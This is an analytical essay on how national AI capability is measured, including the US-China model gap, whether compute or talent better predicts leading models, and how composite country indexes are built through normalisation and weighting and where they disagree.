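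Official Chinese counts are far larger. In 2025, China Daily put the number of large models released in China at 1,509, about fifty times Stanford HAI's count, though the larger figure covers several years. China's internet regulator also had 302 generative AI services on its register at the end of 2024. Companies register to offer a service to the Chinese public, and the service may run on a lightly modified version of someone else's model. The register is therefore a reasonable guide to commercial activity in China, but a listing is not evidence that a model is among the best. The United States has no equivalent register.

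### How far behind the best Chinese model is

The most widely quoted figure for the gap in quality is 2.7%, which Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, gives as the lead of Anthropic's best model over the best Chinese one in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview scored 1,464, according to The Next Web. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

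The 2.7% gap means very little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing a single vote. The 39-point difference is easier to interpret. On the usual scale, it gives a 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, chance that voters prefer the stronger model. This lead is real but small, and it reflects which answers people like rather than which model can finish a difficult piece of work. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but those were differences in test scores, which are measured in a different unit.

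The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. In the simplest form of this method, the chance that a model with capability *θ* completes a task of difficulty *δ* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))), which is 50% when *θ* = *δ*. The ECI also gives each benchmark a slope, because some benchmarks separate similar models better than others.

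Epoch AI's scores can also be used to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Kimi K3, released by China's Moonshot in July 2026, scored 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 156.2 in February and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March, so American models had reached Kimi K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5, was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead also equals about 4.4 months. In an earlier analysis covering 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

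Other measures give very different answers, sometimes for the same model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied several of them to Kimi K3. The American government's centre for testing AI, CAISI (2026), measured DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

| Measure | Source | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, a weighted set of tests | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
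| Kimi K3 on the ECI | Epoch AI's scores | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Chinese and American trend lines on the ECI | scaling01 | 6.1 months |
| Forecast time for China to match an American model of April 2026 | scaling01 | 11 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | CAISI | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's benchmarks | CAISI | About 8 months |

Two of these rows measure the gap differently. The usual gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The 11-month figure is a forecast of when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. A forecast is more relevant to a government that wants to know how long an advantage will last, but this one is uncertain, with scaling01's 90% range running from under nine months to over fourteen.

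Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the tests. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96% to 97% against 96% to 100%. But V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% in a private software test, and 46% to 79% in a mostly private test of abstract reasoning. Every leading model gets nearly full marks on the mathematics tests, so they can't show much of a gap. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and ECI scores support its finding of a gap. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on the ECI, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored eight and a half months earlier.

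Kimi K3's abilities are uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models in Arena's test of front-end coding (designing web pages and other things users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers, reported that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks based on flaws in a web browser's software. The best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 can therefore fairly be called equal to those models for web design, but not for a defence ministry's purposes.

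Estimates of China's AI gap with the US also change within months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October the estimate was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

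In early December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. In January, the gap had been four points. Some of the increase reflects a new version of the index, which gives private questions 60% of the weight and so leaves less room for tuning. But new American models explain at least part of it, because the last six points were added in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one.

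A 3% gap in October is therefore consistent with a large gap in December. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for much more than three months, so any estimate of the gap needs a date as well as a test. Estimates also cover only released models, and laboratories may have stronger unreleased ones.

### Two inputs beside three outcomes

The table shows these outcomes alongside the best available measures of compute and talent from the previous two sections. France's lag is the time from late 2024, when American models had ECI scores similar to that of Mistral Medium 3.5, to the French model's release in April 2026.

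| Country | Share of world compute, by location | Share of NeurIPS authors, by workplace, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Best model's lag on the ECI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% (1st) | 32% (2nd) | 50 (1st) | None |
| China | 10% (2nd) | 37% (1st) | 30 (2nd) | 4 to 5 months (July) |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | 5 (3rd) | Unknown |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | 1 | 16 to 20 months (April) |

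Ranking the United States and China by compute gives the right order on every outcome, while ranking them by this measure of talent gives the wrong one. This is weak evidence for compute, because any ranking of two countries has an even chance of being right by luck, and gross domestic product and private investment also rank them correctly. Adding a third country would lower that chance to one in six, but nobody can say reliably which country is third in compute.

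Changing the talent measure would also change the conclusion. Far more of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States than in any other country in 2022, so counting only these researchers could match where leading models are built as well as compute does. An analyst who picks the talent measure after seeing which country leads can make talent look like either a good or a bad indicator of the ability to build them.

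The sizes of the gaps are a little more informative than the ranks. The United States has about seven times China's compute but only 1.7 times as many notable models, and its best model was less than half a year ahead in mid-2026. If ability rose in proportion to compute, China would be much further behind. Talent or copying could explain the smaller gap in ability, but so could the fact that each further improvement takes much more compute than the last.

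### The case for compute

Compute limits what a laboratory can attempt, because researchers need chips both to train a model and to run the many smaller experiments beforehand that show which ideas work. Chips are also expensive and their number is hard to fake, whereas a country can increase its count of papers or registered models by changing the rules for promotion or licensing.

The best statistical evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They related the benchmark results of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to each model's training compute, release date and developer. The release date accounts for improvements in methods that spread across the field, and the developer accounts for advantages that one company keeps. According to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), the researchers then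 used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes. Among the most capable models, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Among less capable models, the developer's own efficiency mattered more.

This is strong evidence that training compute matters for leading models, but it doesn't settle the question about countries. The study compares models, and a country's chips can be idle, spread among many companies or used to run search engines. Laboratories with good researchers also attract more money and buy more chips with it, so some of the effect that the study attributes to compute may be due to talent. Researchers also developed the shared methods that the release date captures, and the only reason those methods don't give any country an advantage is that others can read the papers.

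Compute is also hard to measure, because American laboratories no longer report how much they use to train their leading models, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI estimates it from hardware or model size where it can, and otherwise sometimes infers it from benchmark results. Using estimates inferred from benchmark results to show that compute explains those results would be circular, so recent comparisons at the frontier deserve less confidence than older ones.

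Companies offer a larger sample than countries, and compute tracks capability much less reliably among them. A company may need a great deal of compute to lead, but buying it is clearly not enough. Epoch AI attributes about 13% of Nvidia's 2025 sales to Meta, and probably no Chinese laboratory bought as much. Yet Meta's best model in August 2026 scored 155.2 on the ECI, below Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Models trained with more compute don't always score higher either. In estimates it labels speculative, Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at more than seven times that of GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147.4 and GPT-5 scored 150.0.

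### The case for talent, and what DeepSeek shows

Good researchers can get more from the same chips. DeepSeek is the standard example. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. Grok 3, which xAI announced a month later, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations and scored 138.7. The Chinese model matched the American one with just over 1% of the compute, and it was built by researchers who had received almost all their training in China.

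Much of that difference can be explained by R1's training method rather than exceptional staff. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that such methods let a laboratory reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. If the tested version of Grok 3 didn't use these methods, they would explain a factor of ten and leave a factor of about nine. DeepSeek was quick to master the method, but OpenAI had introduced reasoning models months earlier. xAI also wasn't the most efficient American laboratory to compare with DeepSeek. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to R1 in both score and compute.

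DeepSeek fell further behind American companies after releasing R1. American models had reached R1's score one to four months before its release. They had reached the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro eight and a half to ten and a half months before its release in April 2026, and the score of its August update about six to eight months ahead. DeepSeek didn't obviously lose its talent in between, but American companies were adding chips much faster. This is what one would expect if compute had become the tighter limit, although a single company's record could have many other causes.

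DeepSeek also had far more hardware than the popular story suggests. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI's compute equals 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek would then have the equivalent of up to 50,000 B300s. Its example is evidence that a strong team can do a lot with a modest share of the world's chips, but not that such a team can manage with only a few chips.

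Those who think talent is the better indicator can also point to countries that have bought chips but made few models. Nvidia names five main buyers for government-backed projects. Of these, Canada, France and Britain each made one notable model in 2025, and the Netherlands and Singapore don't appear in Stanford HAI's chart. But much of this hardware is new, so models may follow, and some of it will serve hospitals and universities that don't plan to build any.

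Counts of researchers can also mislead about which countries are able to build leading models. In a dataset that omits China, India and Germany have the most AI authors and inventors outside the United States, and Switzerland and Singapore have the most per person. None of these four countries appears in Stanford HAI's chart. A country can have tens of thousands of skilled people spread among banks, universities and foreign companies without a laboratory that can train a leading model.

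### Copied answers, open models, rented chips and cheaper training

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes both compute and talent less reliable measures because it passes on some of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories, though nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's uneven abilities. If so, some of a Chinese model's ability came from American chips and researchers. Another country with China's compute and talent but no access to American models would do worse than China has. Distillation is also much better suited to catching up than to leading, because the leader has no stronger model to train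 on.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a similar effect. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. A company with a small team in a country with few chips can adapt one and announce a national model only months behind the leader. Adapting a model takes some skill but doesn't show that the country could train a comparable one from scratch. Judging a country by the quality of its best model therefore requires first checking whose model the developers started with.

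National compute totals don't credit rented chips to the country whose companies use them, which makes compute a weaker measure of the ability to build leading models. Renting also makes talent look like a better signal, because a strong team can rent chips within weeks, much faster than the owner of a data centre could recruit such a team. Talent keeps this advantage only as long as foreign governments allow the rentals.

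Newer methods let small laboratories match older models for less money, but the leaders have the same methods and can use the savings to build something better, so falling costs do not necessarily favour talent over compute. In Epoch AI's example, pre-training GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million, and newer methods could have reached the same performance for $20 million. Epoch AI also points out that the compute for experiments grew, so total development costs may not have fallen. The compute in a model's final training run has therefore become a worse guide to a laboratory's resources, and the laboratory's total stock of chips is a better one.

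### Which measure to use, and when

| | Compute | Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Quarterly sales figures, though new chips can take months to start running | Yearly conferences and career records that people update late |
| Coverage | Fair for the United States and China, poor for everyone else | Patchy for China in career data and for secretive laboratories in papers |
| Resistance to gaming | Hard to fake but possible to hide, as smuggling shows | Weak, because employers can reward people for publishing more |
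| Use for forecasting | Perhaps one to three years ahead | Perhaps a decade ahead |

The forecasting horizons are rough judgements. A data centre under construction today will train models within a year or two, and its owner usually announces it in advance. A student who begins a degree today may lead a project in ten years, possibly in another country.

The record so far fits the view that talent affects capability slowly, if at all. China's share of NeurIPS authors more than tripled between 2019 and 2025, so a forecaster who relied on that share would have expected China's lag behind the United States to shrink steadily. The lag was four to five months in July 2026, shorter than the earlier average of seven but no shorter than China's previous best, and by the end of the year it seemed to be growing again. A forecaster who relied on compute would have correctly expected a lasting American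 lead, but not how narrow it would become that summer.

For the next year or two, compute is the better single measure of whether a country can produce the world's best model. Without the study of 809 models, I would say only that this is probably true, because the country comparison alone could easily be luck.

A separate question, and a more important one for a government deciding what to buy, is whether more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. The inputs are substitutes if it can, and complements if each is of little use without the other. The next table shows the difference using invented formulas. It starts from China's figures of 10 for compute and 37 for talent, treats them as plain quantities, and doubles one at a time.

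| How the two combine | Score now | Talent doubled | Compute doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitutes (average) | 23.5 | 42 | 28.5 |
| Partial substitutes (square root of the product) | 19.2 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Strict complements (the smaller number) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If compute and talent are full substitutes, China gains most by training and recruiting researchers. If they are strict complements, more researchers add nothing until China has more chips. Nobody has estimated how the two combine at the country level, and there may be too few countries to do so.

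Evidence from laboratories suggests that the answer depends on the goal. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements in pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. It finds that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, which implies that talented researchers can still make progress with few chips. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, and even a good idea takes a lot of compute to test in a very large model.

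A laboratory that wants to match last year's best model can therefore substitute talent for a fair amount of compute, particularly if it can read the leader's papers or learn from its models' outputs. At the frontier, talent and compute look much more like complements. Meta and xAI trailed despite having the chips, and DeepSeek, despite its researchers, fell further behind as its rivals bought more hardware. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, describes a similar problem in China Daily: China has built computing capacity that it can't yet fully use, because domestic chips run on different software systems and developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

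## How composite rankings combine the counts

Composite indexes combine dozens of measures, including compute and talent, into one score per country. Index developers choose the indicators, fill in missing values, put the results on a common scale and weight each indicator. Reasonable people could make each of these choices differently, and the choices can change which country ranks first, even with only three countries and two indicators.

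### A ranking worked by hand

The example uses private AI investment in 2025 and AI patents granted in 2024, both from Stanford's AI Index.

| Country | Investment ($ billion) | Patents (thousands) | Investment score | Patent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.88 | 15.92 | 100 | 15.79 |
| China | 12.41 | 97.99 | 2.95 | 100 |
| India | 4.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

Dollars and patents can't be added directly, so the first step is normalisation, which rescales both. The usual method, called min-max, gives each country a score of 100(x − min)/(max − min), where x is the country's value and min and max are the lowest and highest values among the countries compared. China's investment score is 100 × (12.41 − 4.09) ÷ (285.88 − 4.09), or 2.95. India has AI companies and patents, but it scores zero on both indicators because its figures are the lowest of the three countries.

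With a 40% weight on investment and 60% on patents, China scores 0.4 × 2.95 + 0.6 × 100 = 61 and the United States scores 49. With equal weights, the United States leads by 58 to 51. The two countries tie when investment has a weight of about 46%, and the data provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

The method of converting counts to a common scale matters as much as the weights. American investment is so large that min-max scaling puts China and India close together at the bottom, although China has three times India's investment. Taking logarithms first makes each doubling count equally, so going from $4 billion to $8 billion adds as much to the score as going from $140 billion to $280 billion. China's investment score then rises to 26 and America's patent score to 65, and the United States leads even with a 40% weight on investment.

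A weighted average also lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. A geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which favours countries with more even scores across indicators. The American score becomes 100^0.4 × 15.79^0.6 = 33 and the Chinese score 2.95^0.4 × 100^0.6 = 24.

| Method | Weight on investment | United States | China | India |
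|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, weighted average | 40% | 49 | 61 | 0 |
| Min-max, weighted average | 50% | 58 | 51 | 0 |
| Logarithms first, then min-max and weighted average | 40% | 79 | 70 | 0 |
| Min-max, geometric mean | 40% | 33 | 24 | 0 |

Missing data for one country can change the order of two others. Stanford's Vibrancy Tool replaces a missing value with the median of the countries that have one. If India's patent figure were missing, the median of the other two would be about 57,000 patents. India would score 50 on patents, and the United States would have the lowest figure and score zero. With equal weights, China would then lead the United States by 51 to 50. The effect is much smaller with 36 countries, but a country that performs below the median still gains by not reporting.

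India ranks third in every version because it is last on both indicators. Its rank is the only result in the example that doesn't depend on how the indicators are weighted.

### Five indexes with five purposes

The main composite indexes start from different questions, so they also choose different indicators.

| Index | What it is meant to measure | Indicators | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford, November 2024 version) | AI activity, development and impact | 42 | 36 countries |
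| OECD.AI Index | How far governments carry out the OECD's AI Recommendation | 28 | OECD members |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media) | Investment, innovation and implementation | 122 | 83 countries |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights, 2025) | How well a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 69 | 195 countries |
| AI Preparedness Index (IMF) | Readiness to adopt AI | 28 | 174 countries |

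The Vibrancy Tool is closest to the counts in the earlier sections. It includes papers, patents, notable models, private investment and newly funded companies, and largely leaves out general measures such as total research spending. The Global AI Index has similar measures but adds many indicators that aren't specific to AI. Both calculate scores as weighted sums of their indicators.

In its index, the OECD uses only AI-specific indicators and groups them into five policy areas that follow its Recommendation on AI. China and India aren't OECD members, so the index doesn't cover the comparison in most headlines.

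Until 2024, Oxford Insights' index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. It gave equal weight to the indicators within each dimension, the dimensions within each pillar, and the three pillars. Its replacement has six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026).

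The new ranking puts China 8th and Denmark 11th, but a plain average of the six pillar scores would put China 12th and Denmark 5th. China scores much higher than Denmark on AI infrastructure and on development and diffusion, which suggests that these two pillars now count for more than the others.

The IMF takes a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The dimensions contain very different numbers of indicators. Puerta Pereira lists about ten under digital infrastructure and only two entries under regulation and ethics. If the IMF directly averages the entries within each dimension, each regulation entry makes up about an eighth of a country's total, several times the weight given to the share of people who use the internet. One of the two regulation entries, from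 the World Economic Forum, rates how well a country's laws adapt to digital business.

### Weights on paper and in practice

Stanford's method is the easiest to examine because *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lists every weight used in the November 2024 version. Four senior members of the AI Index team each weighted the pillars and indicators from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. Research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6 and policy 4, and the other four pillars have a combined weight of 7. An indicator's share of the final score is its share of the weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total weight.

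| Indicator | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Exports of semiconductor devices and parts | 4.6% |
| Whether the country has a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 3.7% |
| Private investment | 3.6% |
| AI patents granted | 3.3% |
| Balance of men and women among AI talent | 2.9% |

A written strategy therefore counts for more than all the notable models a country produced that year. The four experts probably did not believe it should. They set weights one level at a time, and policy has only three indicators while research and development has thirteen, so each policy indicator gets a large share of its pillar's weight.

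The weights also depend on data quality as well as importance. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave each a weight of only 2, because the data covered some countries poorly. The share of job advertisements that mention AI has a weight of zero, since only 39% of the countries had figures for 2023. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from bad data, but a low weight doesn't always mean that an indicator is unimportant.

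Normalisation changes how much each indicator matters in practice. In 2023 the United States had $67.2 billion of private investment, which set the top of the scale. A country that doubled its investment from $1 billion to $2 billion would have added about 0.05 points to its overall score, while one that moved from the middle to the top of the scale for internet speed would have added almost 1.9 points. The two indicators have nearly the same nominal weight, but internet speed affects the ranking far more for every country except the United States and perhaps China.

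The ranking by country totals also includes several rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills. Luxembourg ranks in the top three on three of them. It scored 26.25 on the tool's sub-index of economic competitiveness for 2023, just below China's 27.09. When Stanford adjusts the whole index for population, Luxembourg comes first with 46.84 and the United States third with 27.29.

Small differences in method matter most where scores are close. For 2023 the United States scored 70.06 points and China 40.17, while the eight countries from third to tenth place were within about nine points of each other, from the United Kingdom at 27.21 to Singapore at 18.15. The United Arab Emirates was only 0.18 points ahead of France. A country with Singapore's score would have gained 4.4 points by publishing its first AI strategy, which would have put it level with France in sixth place.

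In a later release, the United States scored 78.6, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*. The gap between the top two has grown to almost 42 points. India ranks ahead of South Korea, Britain, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Germany and France.

### How far the indexes agree

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) uses correlations to compare five sets of country scores. They come from the Vibrancy Tool, the Tortoise, Oxford and IMF indexes, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which measures digital development in general. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

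The average correlation across the ten pairs of indexes was 0.47. The Oxford and IMF indexes agreed most closely, at 0.93, followed by Tortoise's Global AI Index and Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, at 0.88. The lowest correlation was 0.05, between the Tortoise index and Going Digital. Levy Yeyati then added two indexes of AI governance: AGILE, which covers up to 40 countries, and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which takes a human rights approach. The average fell to 0.33, and the correlation between the responsible AI index and the Vibrancy Tool was −0.44.

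The five original indexes, whose correlations average 0.47, look more like two groups than a set in general disagreement. Scores in Tortoise and Stanford depend mostly on size, since a large country can produce more papers, companies and models. Scores in Oxford and the IMF depend mostly on good institutions and widespread access to technology, which small rich countries can have too. Without the closest pair in each group, the remaining eight correlations average only about 0.36.

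The correlations with income per person fit this explanation. They are 0.70 for the IMF's innovation score and 0.59 for Oxford's, but 0.01 for Stanford's research and development score.

Levy Yeyati argues that the indexes disagree even when they try to measure the same thing, citing an average correlation of only 0.58 between their scores for innovation and research. But these scores have similar names and less similar contents. Stanford's counts papers, patents, models and code, while the IMF's includes tariffs, bank credit and the free movement of capital. The correlation between these two is 0.02, which shows that they measure different things but is little evidence of how well either measures its own subject.

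Coverage also affects the correlations. The Oxford and IMF figures cover well over a hundred countries, as different as Norway and Chad, and almost any two measures of development would rank Norway above Chad. Going Digital covers only 44 countries, many of them rich. If two indexes have a correlation of *r* across all countries, and the scores on one of them vary only *u* times as much within a smaller group, the expected correlation in that group is *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). With *r* = 0.93 and *u* = 0.3, it falls to about 0.6. Coverage could therefore explain a good part of the difference between 0.93 and 0.05, though not all of it. Levy Yeyati also names coverage as a cause, along with the data coming from different years.

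The paper's rank spreads should be read with more caution than its correlations. A rank spread is the difference between a country's best and worst rank across the seven indexes. It is 4 for the United States, 12 for the United Kingdom, 30 for Estonia, 31 for China and 61 for India. India ranks 4th in the Vibrancy Tool and 65th in the IMF index, but the Vibrancy Tool ranks only 36 countries, so part of India's spread comes from the difference in list length.

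One way to remove this effect is to compare the same countries in every index. The table gives the published ranks of five countries, with each country's place among the five in brackets. It omits AGILE, which has no score for Estonia.

| Index | United States | United Kingdom | China | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index | 1 (1st) | 4 (3rd) | 2 (2nd) | 10 (4th) | 32 (5th) |
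| Vibrancy Tool | 1 (1st) | 3 (3rd) | 2 (2nd) | 4 (4th) | 32 (5th) |
| Oxford Insights | 1 (1st) | 5 (2nd) | 23 (4th) | 45 (5th) | 21 (3rd) |
| IMF | 3 (1st) | 12 (3rd) | 29 (4th) | 65 (5th) | 5 (2nd) |
| Going Digital | 5 (2nd) | 15 (4th) | 11 (3rd) | 25 (5th) | 2 (1st) |
| Responsible AI | 5 (2nd) | 4 (1st) | 32 (5th) | 25 (4th) | 6 (3rd) |

India's published ranks vary the most, but among these five countries it is fourth or fifth in every index, which ties it with the United States for the most consistent place. The indexes really do differ on Estonia, which ranges from first to last, and most of their difference on China is also real. Five countries are too few to show how India compares with, say, Japan or Malaysia. A full test would re-rank every country that all the indexes share.

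Levy Yeyati says that the Vibrancy Tool covers no Latin American countries, but Stanford's list includes Brazil and Mexico, so the data need checking. The main finding, that a government can't treat these rankings as interchangeable, doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

### How firm one country's rank is

Comparing indexes shows how rankings change with the question being asked. To see how much the method matters within a single index, its makers have to recalculate the ranking under other reasonable choices. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) do this in unusual detail in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, for the second edition of their index, which covers 135 countries and jurisdictions.

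The check has 47 versions. Seven ways of normalising, three sets of weights and two ways of averaging combine to give 42 of them. Another four rank countries by their positions on the indicators and ignore how far apart the countries are. The last compares countries two at a time and gives each one the weight of the pillars on which it does better.

The geometric mean changed the ranks most, especially with equal weights. Many countries score zero on several indicators, and multiplying the scores lowers their results much more than an ordinary average does. Equal weights also had a large effect, because the published index gives government policy 60%, civil society 10% and wider conditions 30%. Removing any single indicator had much less effect. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved all the countries by a combined total of only 34 places.

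The published ranges are narrower than the full check would give because they use only the 15 versions closest to the official method and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank.

| Country | Official rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| India | 46 | 37–55 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

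The American and Chinese ranges don't overlap, so America ranks higher on responsible AI whichever of these versions is used. China's four-place lead over India is much less certain, because their ranges overlap widely. The official method gives China nearly its best rank and South Africa nearly its worst. Readers couldn't tell this from the ranks of 42 and 77 alone, although it doesn't prove that the method is biased.

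About a third of countries moved more than ten places under the versions that use straight-line scaling. Ranks at the top and bottom changed least. Adeleke and colleagues conclude that the index is reliable, which seems fair for broad groups of countries. But if a country in the middle of the table rises five places between editions, the rise could easily be an effect of the method.

The ranges also cover only uncertainty from the choice of method. Errors in the underlying facts, such as a missed law or a badly coded policy, would add more. Filling gaps in the data with estimates made little difference to most countries' ranks, but using zeros instead moved Antigua and Barbuda and the State of Palestine by ten places or more.

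Stanford's scores have no equivalent ranges, but *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* warns that slight changes in weights can reorder countries below the top few. It also suggests that later versions could let users test other ways of filling in missing data.

### When a new method looks like progress

Index makers have good reasons to change their methods, since AI changes and better data appear, but readers compare the new rank with the old one. Suppose a country ranks 20th one year and 10th the next, and the new method applied to the first year's data would have put it 12th. Eight of the ten places it gained then come from the new method and two from new data. Separating the two effects requires recalculating the earlier year's ranking with the new method.

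China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford index in 2025, when Oxford Insights also changed its question, increased the number of indicators from about 40 to 69 and replaced three pillars with six. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, including its research output, the DeepSeek and Qwen models and progress with domestic chips. They think its true position is probably higher still, because China is hard to assess from outside. They may be right, but the two ranks were calculated differently, so the 15-place rise doesn't measure how much China improved in a year. A new pillar for AI infrastructure would have helped China even if nothing there had changed.

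Corrections can also change ranks. Oxford Insights published the 2025 index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and rankings, and replaced it the next month.

India's rise in the Vibrancy Tool has a similar problem, because its size depends on which earlier ranking one uses. AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports a climb from seventh place in 2024 to third in 2025, and describes it as sustained momentum. But the version Stanford published in November 2024 ranked India fourth, which would make the rise one place instead of four. According to the web page for *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), the 2025 release refined and streamlined the indicators, so the seventh place may come from an earlier year recalculated by the new method.

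India's score fell over the same period, from 25.54 to 21.59, but a country's score can fall even if its AI activity doesn't, because min-max scores are relative to the leader. In the worked example, if American investment doubled and nothing else changed, China's investment score would fall from 2.95 to 1.47. Part of the fall in India's and China's Vibrancy scores may have the same cause, and part may come from the new set of indicators.

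A change in method can also look like decline. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, the United States fell from 5th in the first edition to 27th in the second, and India fell from 25th to 46th. American AI policy changed between the editions, but the index also replaced its structure, dropped the activities of companies and universities, and added a penalty for governments that use AI in ways the index classes as unacceptable. Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing overall scores across the editions. They have matched 14 of the new indicators to old ones so that readers can check, for example, whether a country has gained a binding law on children's rights and AI.

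### Whether to combine the counts at all

The best argument for composites is that single indicators are noisy. If ten indicators of a country's true level are each off by about 10 points, and their errors are unrelated, the average is off by about 3 points (10 ÷ √10). A composite also makes it harder for a government to quote the one table it leads and ignore the rest. The United States is in the top five of all seven indexes that Levy Yeyati compared, which is better evidence of broad strength than first place in any one of them.

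But the errors are often related. A country whose researchers and companies publish little in English will lose points on papers, company databases and code, so averaging those indicators does not remove the error.

A single score can also combine things that nobody would want to trade off. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, objects to indexes that treat technical capability and public accountability as substitutes. In a weighted average, enough chips can make up for people having no way to challenge a harmful system used by their government. A geometric mean limits this but doesn't prevent it, and separate scores would be clearer.

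A pillar's average and its correlation with the overall score can be misleading guides to its importance. WITSA concludes that entrepreneurship is the scarcest capability and the decisive one, because it has the lowest average of the seven pillars (30.6, compared with 62.8 for data) and is one of the two that correlate most strongly with the overall score. But the formation and funding of AI companies are heavily concentrated in a few countries, which alone would give most countries low scores under a method like min-max, as it does to China and India in the worked example. The strong correlation also doesn't show that more start-ups would raise a country's other scores.

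The simplest alternative is a dashboard, which presents the indicators side by side without adding them up. The AI Index report does this, as does part of Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, where users can follow each measure over time next to the overall ranking. A dashboard would show that the United States leads on investment and China on patents, which the weights in a composite ranking can obscure. Readers still have to decide which indicators matter, and with 42 of them, many will pick the ones they already had in mind.

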